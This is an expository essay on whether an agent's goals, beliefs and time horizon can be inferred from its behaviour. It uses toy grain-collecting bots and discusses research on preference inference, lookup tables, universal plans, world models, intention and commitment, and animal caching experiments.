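Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that knowing what a system would do in every possible situation, its full policy, isn't enough to determine what it wants. They describe an agent as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function and *p* is a "planner" that maps any reward function to a policy. The planner includes the agent's biases and mistakes, so it need not plan well. We observe only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*). For any *R*, some planner gives *p*(*R*) = *π*, namely the one that produces *π* whatever the reward is.

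All of these pairs produce exactly the Hoarder's behaviour:

- It wants grain but is short-sighted about getting it.
- It wants nothing and carries out the four rules regardless.
- It is perfectly rational and wants only to do what the four rules prescribe, for which it gets a point each time.
- It hates doing what the rules prescribe, but always chooses what it hates most.
- It hates grain and has the opposite of the first agent's way of choosing, so it collects grain anyway.

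Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Applying *p* to *R* generates the policy, so any pair that explains the policy must contain enough information to generate it. Constructing a pair like the second, third or fourth on the list from the policy takes only a few more lines of code. In any reasonable programming language, these pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing the signs of both *p* and *R* also takes very little code, so the fifth explanation is about as simple as the first.

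Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation of human behaviour we would find sensible is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They support this by pointing to how detailed human biases are. For example, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. To infer what people want, we therefore need what they call normative assumptions, about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives.

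"It wants nothing and carries out the four rules regardless" is a correct account of the Hoarder's code, though it would be a degenerate explanation of a person. A preference for simplicity favours explanations of this kind, so it does well with the Hoarder and badly with people. The proof is less of a problem for prediction, because all the pairs give the same policy and so predict the same moves. The choice between pairs matters when someone wants to help the agent, or to guess what it would do if it became better at planning. With better planning, the short-sighted grain lover would collect more grain, while the grain hater would stop defeating itself and leave the sacks alone.

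Arghal and colleagues cite a proof by Amin and Singh that, under strong assumptions, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The proof assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the experimenter can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. The Hoarder doesn't meet them, because at the river it doesn't act optimally for the final score.

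Knowing an agent's goal isn't always enough to predict what it will do, because we also need to know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system maximises a known utility and correctly understands the effects of its decisions in familiar conditions. They then calculate what we can predict about its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI knows that the first treatment works for 40% of its usual patients and the second for 60%. It then has to treat patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

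Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the world that the AI might have, which agree on everything anyone has observed. For the new patients, one model implies success rates of 20% for the first treatment and 80% for the second, so the AI would choose the second. The other implies 80% and 40%, so it would choose the first. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has, so nobody can predict its choice, even though its goal is known and it always chooses the treatment its model implies is best.

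In some cases, we can still rule out at least one decision an AI might make in new circumstances. Bellot and colleagues call such an AI weakly predictable, and they derive an exact condition for this. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in the old environment. Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities further. If we know only that something has changed, but not how, we can't rule out any decision. The bounds are also looser if the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, but they are still informative if the two are closely related.

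These limits apply to the Planner. If it has always found enough grain nearby, its behaviour doesn't reveal what its map shows beyond the hill. Reading the code solves the problem for the Hoarder, which has no beliefs about unseen places. Researchers can't do this for most AI systems, so they look for evidence inside the model in other ways.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Difficulties like these lead Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) to argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent depends on a "reference frame" of four choices: where the system ends and its environment begins, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal, and what counts as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it's a rock. Dismissing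 such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, which behaviour doesn't supply. The Hoarder counts as adapting if changing direction when a sack moves is enough, but not if adapting requires a different response to the same observation.

Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument and say that a formal definition of frames and a proof are still to come. Their claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, anyone who uses the same variables, situations and utility function will calculate the same MEG score. But physicists have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and nobody has such a rule for goal-directedness. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how useful they are for explanation or prediction.

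Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that any measure can be objective, propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations instead. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, shares their premise that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and works from it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, argues that a measure like MEG addresses the worry about objectivity by making the interpretation explicit. It also concedes that a high score shows only that the behaviour comes close to maximising some utility function, and "not that a particular V is the agent's". So a score for the Hoarder on "grain in the barn" is informative only if it comes with a list of the villages where it was measured and the scores for rival goals, such as "the nearest sack", in those villages.

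## Can a fixed set of rules do what a planner does?

In principle, a fixed set of rules can do what a planner does. The village game has finitely many situations, so we could put the Planner in each one and record its moves in a table. One line might read "at this square, with these sacks in view, on turn 37, step north". The table is a script because it sets out in advance what to do in each situation. We'll call the bot that follows it the Clerk. In every village, the Clerk makes the same moves as the Planner, so it leaves the sack across the river alone.

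A tester therefore can't prove from behaviour alone that a bot isn't following a script. The tester might try to expose the Clerk by announcing that deposits now destroy grain, which its table doesn't cover, but whoever compiled the table could have made the same announcement to the Planner and added its responses. A large enough table will pass, though each new kind of test requires a larger one.

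### Block's machine

Does the Clerk have the Planner's goal, since it makes the same moves? The best-known argument about tables of this kind concerns intelligence. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that can hold an hour-long typed conversation:

1. Take every series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a limited number of words, so the number of series is enormous but finite.
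2. Have a team of programmers pick out those that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To keep the personality consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. When a person types a sentence *A*, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, *B*.
4. When the person types *C*, the machine finds the conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, and continues in the same way.

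The machine responds sensibly to anything the person types, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. The same reasoning applies to purpose. The Clerk doesn't compare routes or predict scores. The Planner did that work earlier, so any foresight in the Clerk's moves comes from the Planner.

One objection is that this would make every computer's intelligence merely that of its programmers. Block answers that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems can produce results that nobody put into it. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games aren't evidence that he is brilliant,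 because the grandmasters came up with all the moves.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that the answer depends on where the table came from. If people wrote the answers, the machine is a recording of those people and shouldn't be allowed to enter the test. But a computer could generate the table from a working model of a human mind. Any computer that runs for a limited time passes through a finite number of states, and the table would represent those states in another form. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with any mental states we would credit to the model.

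The Clerk is a table of this second sort, since a program produced all its entries. McDermott shows that converting a program into a table preserves its behaviour, but not that the conversion preserves everything that matters. If having a goal means comparing possible outcomes, the conversion removes the comparison.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, goes further and argues that a body controlled by such a table would have beliefs and desires. In his view, we attribute these states to explain behaviour, and the most direct explanation is how a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, regardless of the wiring in between. He argues that the table's extreme inefficiency doesn't matter, just as warm-blooded animals spend more energy than cold-blooded ones on keeping a workable body temperature, but both regulate it. He also thinks it doesn't matter that somebody wrote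 everything down beforehand, because Pelczar would still have a mind if a demon had listed all the possible states of his brain before his birth. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

Part of this dispute is about how to use words such as "intelligent", but the Planner and the Clerk also differ in ways we can test by changing their programs. We can redirect the Planner with one edit, as with the taxi that plans its route, but to redirect the Clerk we would have to recalculate its whole table. If the Planner's map wrongly shows the bridge as broken, it will avoid the bridge from every direction, whereas an error in one line of the Clerk's table will cause a strange move in only one situation. These differences matter to anyone who wants to repair or redirect the bot, but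 not to someone who only wants to predict its moves in the situations that the table covers.

### How big is the table?

If each of 30 squares may or may not hold a sack, there are 2³⁰ possible arrangements, or about a billion. Seven possible actions fit into three bits, so a table with one action for each arrangement would take up about 400 megabytes, which is manageable. But the right action also depends on where the bot stands, whether it is carrying grain, and which turn it is. On a 30 by 30 grid over 100 turns, this multiplies the table by 900 × 2 × 100, giving about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries. If sacks could lie on any of the 900 squares, there would be 2⁹⁰⁰ arrangements of grain alone, or about 10²⁷¹, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

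Block's machine has the same problem. He supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, so a conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This defends his argument fairly, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what is inside an actual bot. If a bot plays well in villages where grain can lie anywhere, and its program fits on an ordinary computer, it isn't using a plain table.

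It might still be using a script. The Hoarder's four rules also cover all 2⁹⁰⁰ arrangements, because "step toward the nearest visible grain" applies wherever the grain is. The size argument therefore rules out listing every situation separately, but not a short set of rules that groups situations. Whether such rules can match a planner depends on the task.

### The dispute over universal plans

AI researchers argued about this in the late 1980s. A traditional planning program produced a sequence of steps from one starting point to one end point, which was of little use if something unexpected happened on the way. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, described a planner that starts from a goal condition alone and works out reactions to all the situations it anticipates, including sabotage. He called the result a universal plan. The robot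 carries out different parts of the plan depending on what happens around it.

In the same year, Philip Agre and David Chapman presented Pengi, a program that played a video game without planning ahead. In the game, a penguin moves through a maze of ice blocks and kicks them at bees. Pengi's rules referred to things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", so one rule could apply to any bee on the screen.

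Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued in 1989 that the approach could not work for most problems of an interesting size. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the agent can carry out immediately, which rules out an entry such as "stop and think". He then compared the number of such plans with the number of electronic circuits that could store them. Suppose that a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and decides only whether or not to act. It faces 2ⁿ situations, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different plans. A circuit of *g* gates, each of which combines two signals into one, can take at most

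16<sup>*g*</sup> (*g* + *n*)<sup>2*g* + 1</sup>

different forms, because there are 16 types of gate and each input can come from any gate or sensor. For there to be as many circuits as plans, *g* has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With 30 sensors, the formula gives about 20 million gates, which a modern chip could easily hold. With 60 sensors, it gives about 10¹⁶.

This shows that most plans have no short description, but most are also useless, because a plan picked at random would have the robot do unrelated things in nearly identical situations. Ginsberg accepted that particular plans might need far fewer gates, and he challenged the supporters of universal plans to show that useful ones do. His example was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nilsson had found a compact plan for this, but only by giving the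 robot special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg thought the success was hardly surprising with such sensors.

*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) printed Ginsberg's article with replies by Chapman and Schoppers. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman described a program similar to Pengi that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. He called it Blockhead, a name philosophers also use for Block's machine. Schoppers's defence was mainly that real planning problems, unlike arbitrary functions, have structure.

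It is easy to see how structure helps with the blocks. Three rules are enough:

1. If the tower is finished, do nothing.
2. If nothing is on top of the next block needed, or on top of the part of the tower that is already correct, add that block to the tower.
3. Otherwise, take the top block off a pile that is in the way and put it on the table.

These rules solve the problem from any starting position without looking ahead. But the robot's perception has to compare the tower with the word to identify "the next block needed". Ginsberg's complaint about sensors was reasonable, because perception can do some of a planner's work. Here, though, it only has to check the letters in order, which is much easier than searching through possible sequences of moves.

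Ginsberg's better argument was about problems that nobody has analysed in advance. Schoppers had imagined a baby who keeps moving a robot's blocks. Ginsberg asked what he would do if the baby kept moving his first block while he went to get a second. He might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom. A rule list can include these responses only if its author thought of them or had a planner find them.

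Ginsberg did not object to fast, approximate rules for playing a video game, but said they make it hard for an agent to do better by thinking for longer. He suggested that the ability to improve with more thinking could distinguish cognitive behaviour from other behaviour. In a village too large to search completely, our Planner would do better on a faster computer, but our Hoarder would only make the same moves sooner.

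### Rules that lead back to the goal

Nilsson explains how a list of rules can pursue a goal reliably without making predictions. A teleo-reactive program is an ordered list of conditions *K* and actions *a*:

*K*₁ → *a*₁
*K*₂ → *a*₂
…
*K*ₘ → *a*ₘ

The robot checks all the conditions continuously, so an action such as "move" lasts only while its rule remains the highest one that applies. *K*₁ is the goal, and *a*₁ is to do nothing. The other rules should meet two requirements:

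- **Regression.** Each action normally leads to the condition of some rule higher in the list. More exactly, each *K*ᵢ below the top is the weakest condition under which doing *a*ᵢ will eventually make some higher *K*ⱼ true.
- **Completeness.** In every possible situation, at least one of the conditions is true.

Nilsson calls a list that meets both requirements universal. A robot following such a list always reaches its goal if its sensors and actions work properly. Completeness ensures that the robot always has something to do, and regression ensures that doing it leads to a higher rule. Since the list is finite, the robot must eventually reach the top.

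The Hoarder's rules nearly fit this pattern, since each of the lower three leads to a higher one. But the top rule, depositing the sack, makes its own condition false, so the bot returns to a lower rule. Adding "if this sack is in the barn, do nothing" at the top would make the list satisfy regression for a single sack. Without that line, the Hoarder repeats the sequence for one sack after another. It also fails completeness, because no rule covers the case where no grain is in sight.

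Suppose that in the quiet game the Hoarder has collected the nearest sack and taken two steps home by turn 7. A villager then knocks the sack out of its hands, and the sack lands one square behind the Hoarder. The condition "carrying grain" is now false, so on turn 8 rule 4 sends the Hoarder back one square. It picks up the sack on turn 9, walks three steps to the barn, and deposits it on turn 13 instead of turn 10. The Planner would do the same, since that is the quickest way to get a sack into the barn. The Replayer would keep walking home and try to deposit a sack it no longer had.

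The script has no rule for dropped grain, and the Hoarder doesn't remember having had the sack. It recovers because rule 4 applies to any visible sack, however it got there. Likewise, if a villager hands it a sack, rule 2 applies immediately and it heads for the barn. Recovery from a setback is therefore poor evidence that a bot stores a goal or predicts the future.

Nilsson says that a robot with a universal list will eventually reach its goal as long as the environment doesn't interfere too often. If the villager knocks the sack back to its starting place on every trip, the Hoarder will keep fetching it until the game ends, much as a digger wasp is said to repeat its nesting routine. The Planner could learn to avoid the villager if its model included him. Regression also doesn't require actions to be quick. Each action only has to lead to a higher condition eventually, so the trip across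 the river qualifies even though it wastes most of the game.

In Nilsson's experiments, simulated robots built triangles and other structures out of bars. A robot stayed inactive while its structure was complete, started work if something disturbed the structure, and carried on from the new position if another robot had done part of the job. A real robot with 16 infrared and 16 sonar sensors followed walls and corridors in an office, even when people deliberately tried to confuse it. Nilsson also noticed that because the programs were so good at recovering, they often worked rather well despite containing errors, which made the errors hard to find. For the same reason, a test that only checks whether a bot reaches its goal can miss a faulty rule.

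Planning can also produce a teleo-reactive program. The program's rules resemble the search tree of a planner that works backward from a goal, and Nilsson proposed using such a planner to add rules whenever none applied. The robot could then react quickly in familiar situations and plan in new ones. Ginsberg had objected that an earlier version of this idea turned the universal plan into a mere store of ready-made plans. That description is fair, but it doesn't make the arrangement bad. Such a robot would follow a script most of the time, so we could observe it for weeks without seeing it plan.

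### A Go player that doesn't search

As Orseau and colleagues point out, AlphaGo's policy network only reacts to the position on the board, yet its aim is easy to state. The network can't be a plain table of positions and moves, because a Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ or about 10¹⁷² arrangements. So it must respond to features that many positions share, as the Hoarder's rules do, but nobody wrote those features down as readable rules.

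The network's play serves a distant result because training favoured certain responses. It doesn't need to remember a plan between moves, since each new position gives it enough information to choose another useful move. "Reactive" describes how its outputs depend on its inputs, not the computation that connects them. A large network could, in principle, evaluate possible continuations while calculating a single response. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that some systems trained without an explicit model of their environment nevertheless learn to plan internally. A trained system may therefore plan even if nobody gave it a separate search program.

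### Does wide success require inner structure?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture, roughly one with a model of the world, a goal and a way to search for actions. This question is known as the agent structure problem. A giant lookup table is the obvious counterexample, but something has to produce the table, and that process may contain an agent. Alex Altair later worked on a more formal version of the question, which is whether a policy must have something like an agent's structure if it does well in many environments and its program is too short to be a table.

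The Hoarder does well in countless open villages using a four-line script far shorter than any table, with no model or stored score. So "many environments" has to mean more than many arrangements of grain. A demanding version of the problem would have to include rivers, deadlines and other conditions in which the nearest sack is often the wrong one.

Richens and colleagues prove a related result about one part of this structure, the model of the world. They were responding to an old debate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that the world is its own best model, so that an intelligent agent can keep looking at its surroundings without representing them inside. The theorem makes these assumptions:

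- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the complete state, and it can get from any state to any other.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, such as "reach the bridge, then return to the barn", or a choice between such sequences.
- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance that any agent could have.

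We can work out the transition probabilities of an environment from the way such an agent responds to different goals. Suppose a step east from a muddy square succeeds 70% of the time. We tell the agent to try this step 100 times, returning to the muddy square after each attempt, and to get either more than *r* successes or at most *r*. It should aim for more than *r* when *r* is 20, and at most *r* when *r* is 90. A perfect agent switches at about *r* = 70, the median number of successes. We can therefore learn that the step works about 70% of the time by varying *r* and watching which result the agent pursues, without testing the step ourselves.

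Imperfect agents switch less precisely, so the estimate has an error. If *P* is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error is no more than

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For *P* = 0.7, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to 101 steps. The bound is about the same for an agent that succeeds at least 10% as often on goals of up to 1,001 steps. Even a modest success rate on very long tasks therefore requires accurate information about the world. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that only has to achieve goals with its next action doesn't need such information, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work and not how likely it is to work.

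They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, violating the theorem's assumption about success. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses two conditions that the original proof left out.

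The theorem is stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem shows only that the best controller responds in a fixed way to each state. That response could be the same for every state, in which case the controller would not need a model of the system.

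But the new theorem doesn't solve the agent structure problem. It shows that a policy contains the information needed to predict the world, but Richens and colleagues say this doesn't mean the agent uses that information to plan. If we compiled a Clerk with entries for every goal as well as every situation, the theorem would apply to its table, and we could extract the odds of slipping in the mud from a bot that only looks things up. The theorem also recovers the model of an agent whose goal we already know, so we can't use it to determine whether a bot has a goal.

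The theorem doesn't apply to the Hoarder, because the Hoarder has only one routine. If we ask it to take a sack to the pond and then wait by the bridge, it will carry the sack to its barn as usual. In the mud experiment, it makes the same moves whichever result we request, so we can't infer the chance of slipping from them. The village game doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions either, because its clock never runs backward, so the bot can't return to an earlier state. In a version without a clock, where grain grew back, the theorem could apply to a character that carried out whatever errands players gave it. If the character did them nearly as well as possible, its policy would have to contain an accurate model of the village, even if its programmer had written the policy entirely as if-then rules.

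## What makes a goal long-term?

Doing long tasks is different from having a long-term goal. A character that runs long errands well needs an accurate model of its village, but other people may choose all the errands, and the character may forget each one as soon as it finishes. "Long-term" can mean that an agent's actions have distant effects, that those effects influence what it does now (a long horizon), or that it keeps the same aim for a long time. An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

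A squirrel that buries nuts in October has food in January, so its behaviour has distant effects, but the squirrel may not have a long-term goal. The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels in bare cages on liquid food. When he first gave them nuts, they scratched at the solid floor, pushed the nuts down and made covering movements over them, though there was no soil. These squirrels had never been through a winter. Evolution favoured hoarding because it provided food months later, but a nut alone may be enough to trigger the behaviour.

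### Measuring the horizon

Economists and AI researchers usually use a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, to describe how much an agent values future rewards. A reward *r* that arrives after *k* turns is worth *γᵏr* to the agent now.

Suppose we add seeds to the village game. A bot standing at its barn can have 1 sack of grain straight away, or it can plant a seed that puts 3 sacks in the barn after *k* turns. If its discount factor is 0.9, planting is better when 3 × 0.9*ᵏ* is greater than 1:

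- At *k* = 5, planting is worth 3 × 0.590 = 1.77.
- At *k* = 10, it is worth 3 × 0.349 = 1.05.
- At *k* = 11, it is worth 3 × 0.314 = 0.94.

The bot therefore plants if the wait is at most 10 turns and otherwise takes the sack. With a discount factor of 0.99 it would wait up to 109 turns, and with 0.5 only one. It would also wait longer for a larger crop. With a factor of 0.9, it would wait up to 32 turns for 30 sacks, so it makes little sense to say that its horizon is ten turns without giving the size of the crop.

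A bot with the rule "plant in spring" plants whether the crop takes 5 turns or 500, because the rule doesn't refer to *k*. Varying the delay separates this bot from the discounting one, but a bot that ignores the delay may just be patient. The Planner values a sack on turn 100 as much as one on turn 10, so on turn 20 it plants for every delay up to 80 turns, just like the spring bot. The two differ only when the crop would arrive after the game ends or the seed is a dud. In those cases, the Planner takes the sack and the spring bot still plants.

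A bot that responds to the delay may still be following a simple script. The script "plant if the wait is 10 turns or less" switches at the same point as the discounting bot. If we cut the crop to 2 sacks, the discounting bot stops planting at waits of more than 6 turns, but the script still plants at waits of up to 10. To tell the two apart, a tester has to vary the payoff as well as the delay.

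Western scrub-jays, North American birds of the crow family, cache food by hiding it to dig up later. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* describes two experiments that varied the delay before they could recover it. In one, the jays could hide food in trays that they would get back after 1, 25 or 49 hours, and they used all three about equally. In the other, they didn't favour a tray with a shorter delay or one that they could search for longer. Delays across the study ranged from 7 minutes to 49 hours. The jays might value food equally at all these delays, or they might not represent the delays at all. We have the same difficulty telling the Planner from the spring rule.

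### Near evidence for a distant goal

Testers can't always wait for a distant outcome. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues shows when waiting is unnecessary. It concerns MEG, their measure of how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does.

Suppose a family has to live on the grain in the barn through the winter after the game. Its chance of surviving is 20% with two sacks, 70% with four and 90% with five. The bot can affect the family's survival only through the number of sacks in the barn on turn 100. A bot that cares only about the family will therefore behave exactly like one that cares only about the barn and values two sacks at 0.2, four at 0.7 and five at 0.9.

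This works for any later outcome *T* and intermediate state *S*, as long as the agent's decisions tell us nothing more about *T* once we know *S*. Given a utility function over *T*, we can build one over *S* by averaging:

*U<sub>S</sub>*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*t* | *s*) *U<sub>T</sub>*(*t*).

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions. Any prediction that we could make from a goal about survival, we could therefore also make from a goal about the barn. There may be other goals about the barn that predict the behaviour even better, so

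MEG<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ MEG<sub>*S*</sub>.

MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate state a pseudo-terminal goal. A terminal goal is pursued for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to another goal. The full barn is an instrumental goal, but the bot pursues it as if it were terminal. Under the theorem's condition, an agent directed at a state next week must appear at least as directed at the intermediate state tomorrow.

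The condition fails if the bot can help the family in another way, such as hiring a guard. It can also fail because of something the bot knows. Suppose stored grain saves the family in dry years but goes mouldy and poisons them in damp ones. The bot sees the weather first, then fills the barn in dry years and leaves it empty in damp ones. If the two kinds of year are equally common and we treat this as a single choice, no preference about the barn alone predicts the choice better than a coin toss, so the MEG score for the barn is 0. The score for the family's survival is ln 2, or about 0.69. If we include the weather in the intermediate state, its score is also 0.69, because "full in dry years, empty in damp ones" predicts every choice.

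If an agent shows no direction toward tomorrow's complete state, then by this measure it shows none toward anything later that its actions affect only through that state. But direction toward tomorrow's state doesn't imply a later goal. A bot whose only goal is a full barn makes the same moves for 100 turns as one that fills the barn to save the family. A short observation can therefore show what an agent is heading toward without showing whether it has a further goal. To find out, a tester could change the situation so that a full barn no longer helps the family, for instance by letting the bot know that the family has moved away.

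### Sticking to an aim

An agent can have a long horizon and still be unable to stick to a decision. With a constant discount factor, such as 0.9, an agent's preference between grain and seed doesn't depend on how far away the choice is, since putting both options off by 20 turns multiplies both values by 0.9²⁰. The choices of people and pigeons often fit a different curve, in which a reward *r* after *k* turns is worth *r*/(1 + *ck*). Suppose *c* = 0.3 and the bot can either take one sack immediately or plant it and get a crop of 3 sacks 10 turns later. Twenty turns before the choice, the sack is worth 1/7 = 0.14 and the crop, which is 30 turns away, is worth 3/10 = 0.30, so the bot intends to plant. When it has to choose, the sack is worth 1 and the crop 3/4, so it takes the sack.

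The philosopher Michael Bratman thought that intentions exist partly to prevent this kind of instability. His planning theory of the 1980s treats intentions as partial plans that a person is committed to carrying out and that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires (summarised in Rao and Georgeff, 1991, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*). Someone who has decided to fly on Friday stops comparing Friday with Saturday, works out how to get to the airport, and turns down an invitation to lunch that day. People have limited time to think, so treating some questions as closed helps them.

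Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), put part of this theory into formal logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Their main concept is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* be true if:

1. It has chosen that *p* will be true later.
2. It believes that *p* isn't true now.
3. It won't give up the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

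The third clause makes the goal a commitment, but the computer scientist Munindar Singh pointed out that it has an odd consequence. The theory also assumes that nobody pursues a goal for ever. If an agent must eventually drop its goal, never comes to think it impossible, and is always right when it believes it has succeeded, then it logically must succeed, even if it does nothing. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, repair this by assuming that agents don't put off acting for ever. Singh also objected that an agent couldn't intend the same action twice in a row, since it would have to believe it hadn't just done it. They address this by attaching an expected result to each action. For example, a lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time.

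Rao and Georgeff distinguish three strengths of commitment. We can apply them to a bot that has set out across the bridge for a distant sack:

| Commitment | When the bot may give up the trip | If the bridge collapses | If it comes to prefer a nearer sack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has the sack | Keeps trying | Carries on |
| Single-minded | It believes it has the sack, or can't get it | Gives up | Carries on |
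| Open-minded | It believes it has the sack, or no longer has that goal | Gives up | May turn back |

An agent can also mix these, for example by being open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It can then change its aims, but it doesn't reconsider how to achieve the one it has.

How firmly an agent should commit to its plans depends on how fast its world changes. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. Their "bold" agents finished a whole plan before reconsidering it, while their "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time remaking the same plans, but the cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they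 abandoned hopeless trips and noticed new opportunities. A bot that drops its plans easily in a fast-changing world may therefore be pursuing its goal as well as possible.

It seems clearer to call the Hoarder's rules permanent than to call them a commitment, because they never change but don't fit any of these senses of the word. The Hoarder isn't committed to a particular sack, since rule 4 makes it switch if it has five steps left to one sack and another appears three steps away. It also isn't committed to filling the barn, because it can't conclude that the barn is full enough or that filling it has become impossible. If the barn burned down, the Hoarder would still carry grain to the place where it used to stand. This resembles blind commitment, but even a blindly committed agent stops when it believes it has succeeded. The Hoarder doesn't have intentions in Bratman's sense either, because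 those keep people from reopening questions that they are able to reopen, and the Hoarder lacks that ability.

A script with a little memory can have something closer to commitment. Suppose the program stores the location of one sack as its target, walks to it whatever else comes into view, and clears the target when it has picked up the sack or sees that the sack has gone. If we count its stored records as beliefs, this bot keeps its aim until it achieves it or can't, as Cohen and Levesque require. But the aim lasts for only one trip, and the bot still takes no account of turn 100. The Planner, by contrast, keeps the same score formula throughout the game, but if it searches afresh every turn, it will drop any route as soon as it finds a better one. Researchers also test for this sort of persistence in language models, by checking whether they drift away from the goals they were given.

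### Do animals plan for tomorrow?

Animal researchers have spent decades trying to distinguish behaviour aimed at the distant future from behaviour that merely has distant effects. Much of the argument concerns the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, which *Episodic memory in animals?* (Zentall, 2025) describes as the claim that animals can't act to satisfy a need they don't currently have. On this view, a hungry animal may work for food, but one that has just eaten won't prepare for tomorrow's hunger.

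Hiding food isn't enough to show that scrub-jays plan ahead, because they also hide stones, which will never be any use to them. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues tested whether the jays take the next morning into account. Each of eight birds learned that it would get breakfast if it woke up in one room and none if it woke up in another. During training the only food was powder, which jays can't hide, so they couldn't learn that hiding food there was useful. Then, one evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole nuts. According to *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, the jays hid about 16.3 items on average in the room without breakfast and 5.4 in the other, although they weren't hungry. In a second experiment, one room offered peanuts for breakfast and the other dog kibble, and the birds tended to store each food in the room that would lack it.

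A jay could produce this pattern by following a simpler rule of hiding food where it has been scarce. It would need to remember going hungry in a room, but not to expect to wake up there. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (2021) reports an experiment in which this rule and planning predict different choices. The Eurasian jays matched neither prediction and spread their food about evenly. This result doesn't support the simpler rule, but it also makes it harder to rely on the earlier evidence for planning in that species.

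Other results are also mixed. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, reports that Canada jays didn't store extra food where they would miss breakfast. Squirrel monkeys succeeded in tests of acting against a current desire, while rats and rhesus macaques seemed to fail. The review adds that some of the jay findings have been criticized or have failed to replicate. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis objected to another set of scrub-jay experiments, according to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*. They argued that the birds hadn't anticipated a future desire, because they didn't prefer to store the food that would become more desirable later.

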